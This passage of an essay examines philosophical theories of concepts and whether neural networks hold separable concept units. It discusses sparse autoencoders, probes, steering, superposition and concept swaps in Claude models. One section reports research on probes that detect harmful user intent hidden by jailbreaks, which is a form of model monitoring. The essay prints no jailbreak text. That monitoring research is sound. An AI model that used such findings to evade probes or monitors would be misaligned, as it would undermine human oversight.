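The usual objection to exemplar theory is that people also know things about whole categories, such as that birds lay eggs, and can understand combinations of concepts they have never seen an example of. If a neural network worked as the theory describes, it would store many particular birds, and "bird" would appear only as the result of comparing a new input with them. A search for a single "bird" unit would then probably fail.

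### Concepts embedded in theories

The raccoon case suggests that people rely on beliefs about what makes something a dog. According to the theory theory, concepts resemble the terms of a scientific theory, whose meanings depend on one another. A penguin is a bird because of its ancestry and inner nature, even though it doesn't look much like a robin. Two wrestling children may be playing or fighting, and an observer decides which by considering what they are trying to do.

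The theory also helps explain how children's concepts change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it plausible that children radically reorganise their concepts when they learn to distinguish weight from density and air from nothing, but it calls many other proposed cases controversial.

If a concept's meaning depends on its place in a whole theory, however, any difference in belief could make it a different concept. An ornithologist and a four-year-old would then have different concepts of "bird", and the child's own concept would be different a year later. Similarly, training a network further on almost any subject could slightly change the meaning of "bird", even if the direction representing it stayed the same. A researcher also couldn't expect to change "bird" without changing "egg", "feather" and "nest", so separability would be hard to achieve.

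### Fodor's atoms

In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), the philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected all of these accounts because each makes a concept depend on its relations to other concepts. *The Concept Concept* (2000), a review of the book, describes the two parts of his alternative, informational atomism. The first is that a concept's identity depends on a law-like relation between the mind and something in the world, and the second is that most concepts have no internal structure. On this view, the concept "bird" means bird because birds reliably cause thinkers to use it. *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020) explains that atomists don't care how the causal connection works. One person may recognise birds by their song and another by their feathers, and both have the same concept.

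The concept "penguin" therefore doesn't contain the concept "bird". Most people believe that penguins are birds, but a child who thinks they are fish can still have the concept "penguin". The concept "game" has no definition because it has no parts from which to build one.

The strongest support for atomism comes from cases where people refer to something they are wrong about. Saul Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic and that Gödel had stolen his work. If "Gödel" meant "the discoverer of incompleteness", everyone who used the name would have been talking about Schmidt. Most philosophers think they would have been talking about Gödel and falsely crediting him with the discovery. Atomists extend this argument from names to other concepts.

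The main difficulty is explaining how people learn concepts. Suppose that they learn a concept by guessing what falls under it and testing the guess. They can guess that bachelors are unmarried men if they already have the concepts "unmarried" and "man". But if "bird" has no parts, the only adequate guess is that birds are birds, and nobody can make that guess without already having the concept. Fodor accepted much of this conclusion, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes his claim that all lexical concepts, roughly those that a single word expresses, are innate. By 2008, according to *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism* (2013), he had concluded that nobody can learn any concept at all. This is hard to believe of a concept like "carburettor", and harder to apply to a network that starts with random weights. A defender could deny that learning is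 guessing and testing, and say that training sets up the causal connection directly.

In *Informational Atomism Versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts*, Molder (1999) objects that atomism leaves out a concept's cognitive significance, roughly the difference between thinking of a man as Orwell and as Blair. Atomists can answer that a thinker may have two primitive symbols for the same man, but then reference alone no longer distinguishes one concept from another.

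Fodor's atoms have no parts with meanings of their own, but they need not be physically simple. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn point out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that a representation can be spread over many neurons and still have no such parts. The direction (0.6, 0.8) for "text in Arabic" uses two neurons, but neither 0.6 nor 0.8 means anything by itself, so the direction could be atomic in Fodor's sense. A concept spread over features that have their own meanings, such as "adult" and "male" for "bachelor", would not be atomic.

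An SAE atom could therefore be a Fodorian atom, but it isn't necessarily one. The "greyhound" atom that absorbs "dog", for example, has two meaningful parts in the network. An atom's label doesn't show whether the atom has parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that a label can have parts when the thing it labels does not, so an atom labelled "Arabic legal document" may contain nothing that means "Arabic". For that atom to be Fodorian, its activity would also have to depend lawfully on Arabic legal documents, which a researcher can't establish by reading only the passages that activate it most.

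### What the five theories predict about a network

The five theories are about people, so applying them to networks takes some extrapolation. Suppose a researcher removes whatever represents "wings" from a network that recognises birds.

| Theory | What carries "bird" | Response to a penguin | Effect of removing "wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The carriers of its defining parts, together | As strong as to a robin | If wings are part of the definition, nothing counts as a bird |
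| Prototypes | A weighted set of typical attributes | Weaker than to a robin | The robin's score drops from 7 to 6 and it still counts; the penguin's drops from 4 to 3 and it does not |
| Exemplars | Many stored examples, with no single carrier | Strong if the network has stored similar penguins | Birds match the stored examples less well |
| Theories | Its connections with other concepts | Depends on what the network infers about the animal | Small, if other information still implies that the animal is a bird |
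| Atomism | One carrier without meaningful parts | Active, at no particular intensity | "Bird" keeps its meaning, though the network may recognise fewer birds |

A weak response to penguins would fit the prototype theory, but it would also fit atomism if the network recognised birds by their typical attributes. Removal distinguishes better between the theories. Of the five theories, atomism is the closest to the claim of simplicity, that a unit has an intensity and no further structure. On the classical theory, only the most basic concepts would be simple.

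### Whether "concept" names one kind of thing

Each of these theories explains something different well, which suggests that people may use several kinds of representation. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) surveys the main theories, and the Stanford entry credits Laurence and Margolis with a pluralist proposal. A concept might have an atomic core that fixes what it refers to, with an attached prototype for fast recognition and an attached theory for careful reasoning. In Daniel Weiskopf's version, there is no core, and a person would have several "cat" concepts, one a prototype and another a theory, and use them for different tasks. It is then unclear what makes them all concepts of cats, since the prototype might exclude a hairless, three-legged cat that the theory would include.

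Edouard Machery argues that psychologists should stop talking about concepts and study prototypes, exemplars and theories separately, as different types of representation. In his view, if concepts exist, they must form a natural kind, a class whose members share many properties that scientists can discover beyond those used to pick them out. Gold is a natural kind because all samples of it share a melting point and a density, which people didn't need to know in order to collect it. Machery thinks prototypes, exemplars and theories have too little in common to form such a kind.

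Some critics reply that Machery's standard is too strict. Pendulum clocks and quartz clocks have little in common physically, but "clock" is still a useful category because of what clocks do, and concepts may similarly form a functional kind. Other critics accept the standard and argue that concepts meet it. The functional reply is plausible, but it doesn't give interpretability researchers everything they might want, because we can know that two things are both clocks and still know little about what is inside them. If a network used a prototype of dogs to label photographs and a separate set of connections to answer questions about dogs, a researcher who found one would have no reason to expect the other to look similar.

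### When a network has a concept

Philosophers who write about networks usually look for a test that a network could pass, rather than choosing among these theories. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) uses a deliberately undemanding test that doesn't require consciousness or mental states. A network captures a concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, if its activation patterns distinguish those things from others. It captures the concept's meaning if it also represents some of the inferences the concept supports, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur.

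Räz sees some evidence for meaning. In one study, a network that learned to classify scenes had apparently developed a detector for aeroplanes, although its labels were for scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". But it is hard to tell which concept the network has developed, because researchers identify the detector by a set of examples, and the same examples fit several concepts. Räz points out that the network may register a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. Automatic matching makes this worse, because it can only choose from concepts on a prepared list. An earlier version of the article, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), recommends applying several imperfect methods to the same network and trusting the concepts on which they agree. This would help only if the methods didn't all make the same mistake.

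Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that concepts, even modestly understood, should also be fairly stable, open to revision and connected with other concepts. His example comes from studies of a parrot named Alex, who answered questions about whether objects had the same colour or shape, including colours that were new to the test. To have the concept of one colour, a thinker needs another colour to contrast it with and at least two properties of a different type, such as two shapes, that the colours can combine with.

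Boge thinks that the networks of the time had what he calls functional concept proxies rather than concepts. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but fails to do so in at least one task outside that set. A network might sort photographs of dogs perfectly but fail at a new problem that requires it to use the connection between dogs and legs. He doubts that training a network to minimise one fixed measure of error can produce the open-ended connections that human concepts have.

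The definition is permissive enough to include an automatic door, which Boge grants presumably has a proxy for "person" because its designers built one in. He thinks neural networks are remarkable for developing proxies themselves. It is less clear that the definition separates proxies from concepts, because people also fail at some tasks that involve a concept they have. A child, for example, may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. The argument from training is also weaker than it looks, since a single objective, such as predicting text, can reward many different abilities. Boge's examples include AlphaFold2 and the chatbot LaMDA, and he expected that later systems might make it easier to defend attributing concepts to networks.

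Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions that experiments can test. A part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, but denies that single units store them.

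His main target is network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 and which produced the aeroplane detector. The method compares the region of an image where a unit is most active with the region that a person has marked as, say, an aeroplane, and divides the area of their overlap by the total area they cover. Freiesleben complains that even the best examples reached only 30 per cent and that Bau and colleagues counted anything above 4 per cent as a match. A score of 30 per cent is better than it sounds, because two 100-pixel regions must share about 46 pixels to reach it. But the 4 per cent threshold is low, since two such regions would need to share only about 8 pixels to pass.

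In ResNet, an image classifier, only about a quarter of the concepts on the list matched any unit, while as many as 37 units matched "aeroplane". In follow-up work, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected classes by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that ResNet would probably still recognise aeroplanes quite well even with all 37 removed. That doesn't follow if the units duplicate one another, because removing a few could do little harm even if the group as a whole were essential. His case against one unit per concept is still strong, but it doesn't extend to directions, which can use many units at once.

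Fodor (1998) required that concepts act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, serve as parts of thoughts and of one another, and be shareable between people. He also required that many concepts be learned, which fits awkwardly with his later view. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick (2022) left learning aside and derived four experimental tests from the other requirements.

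Several years ago, they generated images of 18 made-up classes with names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy outline. A dax, for example, was always a horizontal arrangement of smooth ovals. They tested five image networks, three of which other researchers had already trained on large collections of pictures.

- **Groundedness:** a network should assign the right class when only a relevant property of the image changes. Accuracy was about 98 per cent. When a misleading colour accompanied each class in 99 per cent of the training images, the pretrained networks still reached about 75 per cent on images that broke the pattern, against 5.6 per cent for guessing.
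- **Same type in every combination:** a probe that has learned "vertical" from some classes should recognise it in others. Probes that learned from many classes did well, and those that learned from only one class per concept still reached about 75 per cent.
- **Modularity:** removing the information about layout should leave the information about shape and outline intact. This mostly worked, though with less varied training data the removal sometimes damaged the other properties too.
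- **Causality:** after the removal of layout, the network should no longer be able to tell apart classes that differ only in layout. All five networks failed, because their accuracy on layout stayed far above chance.

The networks thus met a condition like Freiesleben's first and failed one like his second. Layout might, for example, be encoded along two directions, one that the probe used and another that the classifier used. Removing the probe's direction would then stop the probe from detecting layout without affecting the classifier. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "horizontal" and "oval" but also have a separate symbol for the combination, and may use only that symbol when it labels something a dax. A check of successive layers was inconclusive. The networks recognised classes only in later layers than the properties that make them up, which is consistent with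 building the classes from the properties, but mistakes about an image's class usually didn't correspond to mistakes about its properties until the final layer.

The failure could also have come from the removal tool, which could remove only linear information. In the main results it erased only the most prominent direction for each concept. When the researchers erased more directions, accuracy fell for every property, including those they had meant to preserve. Lovering and Pavlick therefore don't conclude that the networks lacked causally effective concepts, and they note that another removal method might give better or worse results for the same representations. Passing all four tests would still not have been enough for Fodor, because the made-up classes are simple conjunctions, in which the order of the parts makes no difference, and a thinker also has to distinguish "the dog bit the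 man" from "the man bit the dog".

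## Evidence that concepts can be read and changed separately

Lovering and Pavlick could read an image's layout from one direction, but erasing that direction did not stop their networks from using layout. Researchers may therefore be able to read a concept without being able to change it. Most experiments test only part of separability. Probes test only whether a concept can be read. Steering or ablation (removing a direction or a component) can show that a direction affects the network's behavior, but researchers also have to measure the effect on other concepts to show that the direction affects only one.

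### Why superposition would keep concepts apart

The main theoretical reason to expect separability comes from Elhage and colleagues. They observe that most properties are absent most of the time. For example, most positions in a photograph contain no horizontal edge, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. There are also many more useful properties than a layer has neurons. A network gains by storing more of these properties until the harm from interference outweighs the benefit of adding another.

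Features interfere little with each other because few are active at once and the space has many nearly perpendicular directions. Representing a property as a direction also lets a neuron in the next layer detect it with a single weighted sum. If this argument is right, ordinary training should produce many features whose directions overlap only slightly. A researcher could then read a feature with a dot product, and change it by adding or subtracting its direction, with little effect on other features.

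For a network without activation functions, Elhage and colleagues write the trade-off roughly as

loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features at full length, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. Such a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. A ReLU changes this by making negative overlaps harmless when only one feature is active.

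They tested the idea in 2022 on small networks that compress a list of numbers x into a shorter list h and then try to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of x stood for one feature. It was zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance, and how many it stored depended on how often they were zero. When all five were always active, it stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

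When a network has one dimension for two equally important features, the expected errors can be calculated by hand. Let p be the chance that each feature is active. The network can give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the other, for an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can use superposition, representing the two features in opposite directions. It then makes errors only when both are active, and without a bias the expected squared error is p²/3. If both features are always active, the errors are 0.083 for the dedicated dimension and 0.333 for superposition. If each is active one time in ten, they are 0.031 and 0.003. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch in trained networks and compare it to a phase change in physics.

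Two features with opposite directions can be told apart only as long as they rarely occur together. Steering can break this condition because it adds a concept to inputs where it would not normally appear, often at high intensity. In the earlier 4,000-dimensional example, adding one concept at intensity 1 typically changes the reading for another by only 0.016, but adding it at intensity 50 changes that reading by 0.8. Superposition therefore predicts that steering will leave other concepts mostly intact at low intensity but disrupt them at high intensity.

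The experiment started from a ready-made list of discrete features and also made each feature active independently of the others. Real properties are not independent, since a text that mentions a clause probably mentions a contract too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note with preliminary results, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) tried a version with two groups of 100 features, in which only one group could be active at a time. In the trained network, features tended to excite others in their own group and inhibit those in the other group. Removing this pattern made the network perform worse, because the pattern was counteracting interference. The evidence for separability is therefore stronger for unrelated concepts than for those that usually occur together.

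### Reading a concept

Linear probes can read even quite abstract concepts. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a user of the language model Gemma 2 9B was asking for something harmful. To make the task hard, they added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to the harmful requests and put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the text's words. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. The probes were nearly perfect on both sets.

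A probe that only detected dangerous words would have failed on the harmless tasks, so the layer must have contained something closer to the user's intent. Word counts explain more of the success in easier tests. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of detecting and steering concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples for each concept. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Linear probes scored 0.940 on average, while a classifier that only counted the words in the text, without using the network, scored 0.914.

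SAEs seemed able to find readable concepts without labelled examples. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer language model. The SAE's atoms included one for Hebrew text and one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Many researchers hoped that the atoms of larger SAEs would match the concepts that larger models use.

The DeepMind team tested this hope on harmful intent, with disappointing results. A probe that used a single SAE atom could not even fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 atoms could, but they did clearly worse than ordinary linear probes on the new kinds of prompt. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activation vectors, which suggests that the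 SAE had discarded some of the information.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested SAEs under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they found a stronger method to compare them with. The DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority after these and other results, though it still found SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in datasets.

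These results show that SAEs fail, but it is less clear that the concepts themselves are inseparable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. An SAE can therefore miss features that are present. The success of the linear probes is also ambiguous. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the probe's direction could be a mixture of many other concepts. A researcher could then read harmful intent accurately but could not change it without changing those other concepts.

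### Changing a concept

Anthropic followed its 2023 work with *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. To steer it, the researchers clamped an atom, which means holding its intensity at a chosen value α while the model runs. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the procedure, it changes the atom's intensity in the SAE, rebuilds the activation vector and then adds back whatever the SAE had originally failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the result is simply

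new a = a + (α − z)d

where d is the atom's direction and z is its intensity before the change. Clamping is thus steering by whatever amount is needed to reach α. In the best-known example, clamping an atom for the Golden Gate Bridge to a high value made Claude bring the bridge into its answers to unrelated questions.

That example shows that an atom can have a strong and recognisable effect, but the model also failed to answer the question, so the example is poor evidence that everything else stayed the same. To measure both effects together, Wu and colleagues steered the Gemma models toward a concept while the models responded to ordinary instructions. Another language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is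 zero. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept using half of the instructions and reported the scores on the other half.

| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
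| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE atom with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE atom that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering toward it. Using labelled examples to choose SAE atoms greatly improved detection but not steering. Researchers therefore cannot always change a concept along the direction they use to read it.

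Prompting scored highest, but this is weak evidence about separability, because prompts also work by changing the model's activation vectors and the models were trained to follow them. The more relevant result is that stronger steering lowered the instruction-following score under every method, as would be expected under superposition. ReFT-r1 gave the most encouraging result for separability. It used only one direction per concept, yet in one layer of the smaller model it scored 0.633, against 0.637 for LoRA. Good steering directions may therefore exist even where probes and SAEs fail to find them. But ReFT-r1 learns from examples of the desired responses, so its directions may include other things that those responses have in common.

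Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels were partly to blame for the SAE results. A language model had written the labels, which often described particular words instead of broader ideas. To test this explanation, Jørgensen and Hansen labelled atoms in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For example, an atom got the label "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They then kept the 50 best matches between atoms and labels and chose a steering strength for each.

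With labels from several of the websites, SAE steering did about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but worse than prompting. The labels predicted the effects of steering almost as well without the step that selected atoms for their effect on the output, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen. Unlike the linear probes in the original benchmark, these atoms could be used both to read a concept and to change it.

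The result shows that some SAE atoms steer well, but we cannot infer from the 50 best matches how most atoms behave. The standard was also modest, since LoRA had scored only about 0.6 out of 2 on this model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with atoms as "controlled damage".

### Changing one concept and leaving the rest

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make more precise interventions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They use a method called the Jacobian lens to look for representations that a model can put into words. For a given layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation vector would affect what the model writes at that point and afterwards, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activation vector in that direction makes the model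 more disposed to produce that word or word piece.

To answer "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation vector:

new a = a + V(c′ − c)

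The columns of V are the two word directions, c holds the amount of each, and c′ holds the same two numbers in reverse order. If the vector contained 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it would now contain 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

To get that answer, the model must still have been computing a number of legs, so the swap had changed the animal and left the rest of the question intact. On 50 two-step questions like this, swapping in a random alternative from the same category produced the right new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model was using the animal to find the number of legs, and that the swap didn't work only because the direction for "spider" contained some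 of the answer, "8".

The researchers also tested whether the same swap works for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept had only a small component along its word direction, so the model may have represented it in another way.

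A swap can also work across languages. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long", which changed its meaning without changing its language.

These results are better evidence of separability than probes or ordinary steering, but they don't show that the swap leaves other concepts unchanged. The swap preserves everything perpendicular to the two word directions, but the vocabulary has more words than the layer has dimensions, so many other word directions can't be perpendicular to both, and the swap may affect those concepts too. The success rates wouldn't reveal small changes of this kind, because they only count how often the expected answer ranked first.

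The other problem is that the swap may change only part of what carries the concept. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a question about the passage. The model then answered that the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar for all eight passages.

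This is highly selective, which researchers would want for some purposes. It also means the swap left part of the model's representation of the passage as Spanish unchanged. The same may be true of layout in Lovering and Pavlick's experiments.

A further experiment suggests why success at reading a concept so often differs from success at changing it. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unstated concept by averaging activation vectors, much as the difference-in-means method does. They then split the probe's direction into a combination of 25 word directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the word directions from changing in response.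 A probe's direction can evidently consist mostly of information that has little influence on the answer.

### Near-discrete representations of grammar

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, gives a reason to expect concepts to separate more cleanly in some areas than in others. Linguists have long disagreed about whether language works with discrete symbols and rules or with continuous degrees of similarity, and Boleda argues that it does both. For example, an English speaker must choose either "is" or "are", while the meanings of "fast" and "swift" overlap without a sharp boundary.

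Neural networks can work both gradually and almost discretely because of their activation functions. The sigmoid function, for example, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Near zero it responds gradually, giving 0.5 for an input of 0 and 0.62 for an input of 0.5. Further from zero it acts almost like a switch, giving 0.007 for −5 and 0.993 for 5. Boleda argues that language models learn to use the switch-like range where language is nearly discrete, because this improves their predictions. She counts a network's processing as nearly discrete if a small part of the network has a causal role in processing a single piece of linguistic information, in a way that people can interpret.

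One of her examples comes from a 2019 study of a translation network. Changing a single neuron's activation for the word "supported" switched the French translation from the past tense ("a appuyé") to the present ("appuie") and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, which makes it a clean example of separability. Her other example from the same study is less clean. Changing one neuron switched the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" from feminine to masculine, but the new phrase, "los partidos interesados", can only refer to political parties. Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the network could not change the gender without choosing another noun.

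Boleda also describes a group of attention heads in GPT-2, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Attention heads are components that move information from one token to another. Some heads in the group detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the output. Few descriptions of a language model come closer to a set of explicit rules. But when researchers removed the heads that copy the name, other heads partly took over, and the model could still complete the sentences. Another study found that about 90 per cent of the attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 have several unrelated functions.

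Boleda acknowledges both facts but argues that the other 10 per cent are more interesting, because nothing forced the network to give those heads a single function. This is a reasonable argument that near-discrete parts exist, but it supports separability more for grammatical concepts such as "past tense" than for word meanings such as "dog". Boleda herself says that models represent word meanings in a much more distributed way. Researchers have also looked hardest for discrete parts in grammar, where linguists had already supplied the categories.

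### Interference between the steps of a computation

Even if every feature in a layer had its own direction, the connections between layers could mix them. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, suppose the next step should simply pass each feature on. The effective connection from each feature to itself is 1, as it should be, but its connection to each of the others is −0.5 instead of 0. Olah and colleagues call these unwanted connections interference weights, and a network can't avoid them when it packs features this tightly.

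In two copies of a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, trained from different random weights, the useful connections were clearly positive, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic's researchers had seen the same pattern when they compared two real one-layer models in 2023. For the base64 atom, and in a more complicated toy network, some interference weights were as large as some useful connections, so deleting all the small connections would not solve the problem.

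This affects how much we can conclude from circuit tracing, in which researchers follow a computation through a model step by step. The main tool is the attribution graph, which shows how features contributed to one output. Olah and colleagues explain that Anthropic designed these graphs largely to avoid interference weights. Most features are inactive on any one input, so most of these unwanted connections have no effect there. A graph can therefore show clearly separate features in one sentence even if the same features would interfere with others in a different sentence. Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing how a model works in general.

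### Why the other six claims remain open

These experiments support a limited form of separability. Researchers can read many concepts from single directions and change some of them precisely enough to redirect a model's answer, particularly when the concepts are unrelated and the change is moderate. A more direct test would measure many other concepts before and after each change.

Even perfect results on such a test would not establish which units are the network's real ones, because more than one set of units could pass. In the earlier example of a town's position, a researcher could change the distance east without affecting the distance north, but could also change the distance north-east without affecting the distance north-west. Gurnee and colleagues likewise note that an activation vector can be decomposed into word directions in many ways, and they choose among these by limiting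 the number of directions they use.

The swaps also don't show that concepts are simple. They change how much of a direction is present, and could work reasonably well even if the concept's activation vectors lay along a curve. The country experiment provides some evidence for recombination, since one direction for France worked in questions about capitals, languages and continents. But France had much the same role in each question, and nobody swapped it in pairs such as "France invaded Spain" and "Spain invaded France". The experiments provide even less evidence for constant meaning, because the Jacobian lens averages over a thousand prompts, which hides any differences between them.

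Gurnee and colleagues also found a possible counterexample to completeness. Claude could continue a passage with line breaks in roughly the right places, which requires tracking each line's length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but had no effect on the line breaks. Claude may represent line length in a form that the lens can't detect, or it may have no separate unit for line length in this task.

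Finally, the lens produces a direction for every word in the vocabulary, regardless of which concepts the model has. A successful swap shows that the model uses something along that direction, but not that it divides up concepts the way the vocabulary does.

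## Whether the units can be counted and matched to human concepts

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought we should not believe in a kind of thing unless we can say when we have one of it and when we have two, a view he summed up as "no entity without identity". He asked whether the possible fat man in a doorway is the same man as the possible bald man in that doorway. Nothing could settle this, so he saw no point in talking about merely possible men. Sets pass his test because two sets are the same exactly when they have the same members. It is harder to give a general rule for when two properties are the same. Having a heart and having kidneys seem to be two properties, even if every creature with a heart also has kidneys.

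For concept units to have determinate identity, there should be an answer to how many a layer contains and whether the "dog" unit one researcher finds is the same one another finds. Two atoms might count as the same unit because they point in the same direction, because they are active on the same inputs, or because changing them has the same effects. These criteria can give different answers. Most experiments compare directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

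### Six atoms or nine

Smith's example of coloured shapes has two candidate lists of units. Each picture shows a circle, a square or a triangle in red, green or blue. Suppose the network has six perpendicular directions of length one, three for the colours and three for the shapes, and adds the two that apply. The activation vector for a blue square is then blue + square. An SAE with one atom for each of the six directions reconstructs every activation vector exactly, using two active atoms at intensity 1.

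Another SAE could have nine atoms, one for each combination, such as

blue-square atom = (blue + square) / √2

where dividing by √2 keeps the atom's length at one. This SAE also rebuilds every picture exactly, but it needs only one active atom, at intensity √2. As with the "greyhound" atom earlier, the sparsity penalty is lower for the single atom, so it favours the nine atoms even though we built the layer from six. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use the example to explain why a larger SAE need not come closer to the network's own units. A small SAE has no room for all the combinations, but a large one does.

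Further evidence can sometimes favour one SAE over the other. If a picture has its colour at intensity 0.2 and its shape at intensity 1, the blue-square atom alone leaves a squared error of 0.32 out of 1.04, while the six atoms leave none. If the training pictures included no green triangles, the six atoms could still rebuild one, but the other SAE would have no atom for it. The next layer might also use colour without using shape. In a real network, though, two features may almost always occur together in the same proportion, and these tests would then do little to distinguish the SAEs.

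Even the list of six directions is not completely determined. Adding any vector v to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves the activation vectors unchanged, because every picture has exactly one colour and one shape, so v cancels. The difference between the blue and red directions also stays the same. These pictures therefore determine how the activation vector changes when blue is replaced by red, but they don't determine a direction for "blue" by itself.

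### When a sparse combination is unique

There is a mathematical condition under which an activation vector has only one sparse decomposition. Suppose all atoms have length one, and let μ be the largest overlap between any two of them, meaning the largest dot product when we ignore its sign. If a vector combines at most K atoms, and

μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

then no other combination of K or fewer atoms gives the same vector. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, build their account of concept units on this condition, which comes from earlier work on recovering signals from few measurements.

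To see why, suppose two different combinations gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K atoms that adds up to zero. Take the atom whose intensity is largest in size, and call that size c. This atom contributes c to its own reading, and the other atoms, of which there are at most 2K − 1, would have to cancel that contribution. But each of them changes the reading by at most μc, so together they change it by at most (2K − 1)μc, which is less than c and therefore too small to cancel it.

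The limit on overlap is 0.2 with three active atoms and about 0.01 with 50. The three directions A, B and C, 120 degrees apart in a plane, overlap by 0.5. This is within the limit of 1 for K = 1 but above the limit of 0.33 for K = 2. For example, A + B equals −C, so the same vector has two descriptions if intensities can be negative.

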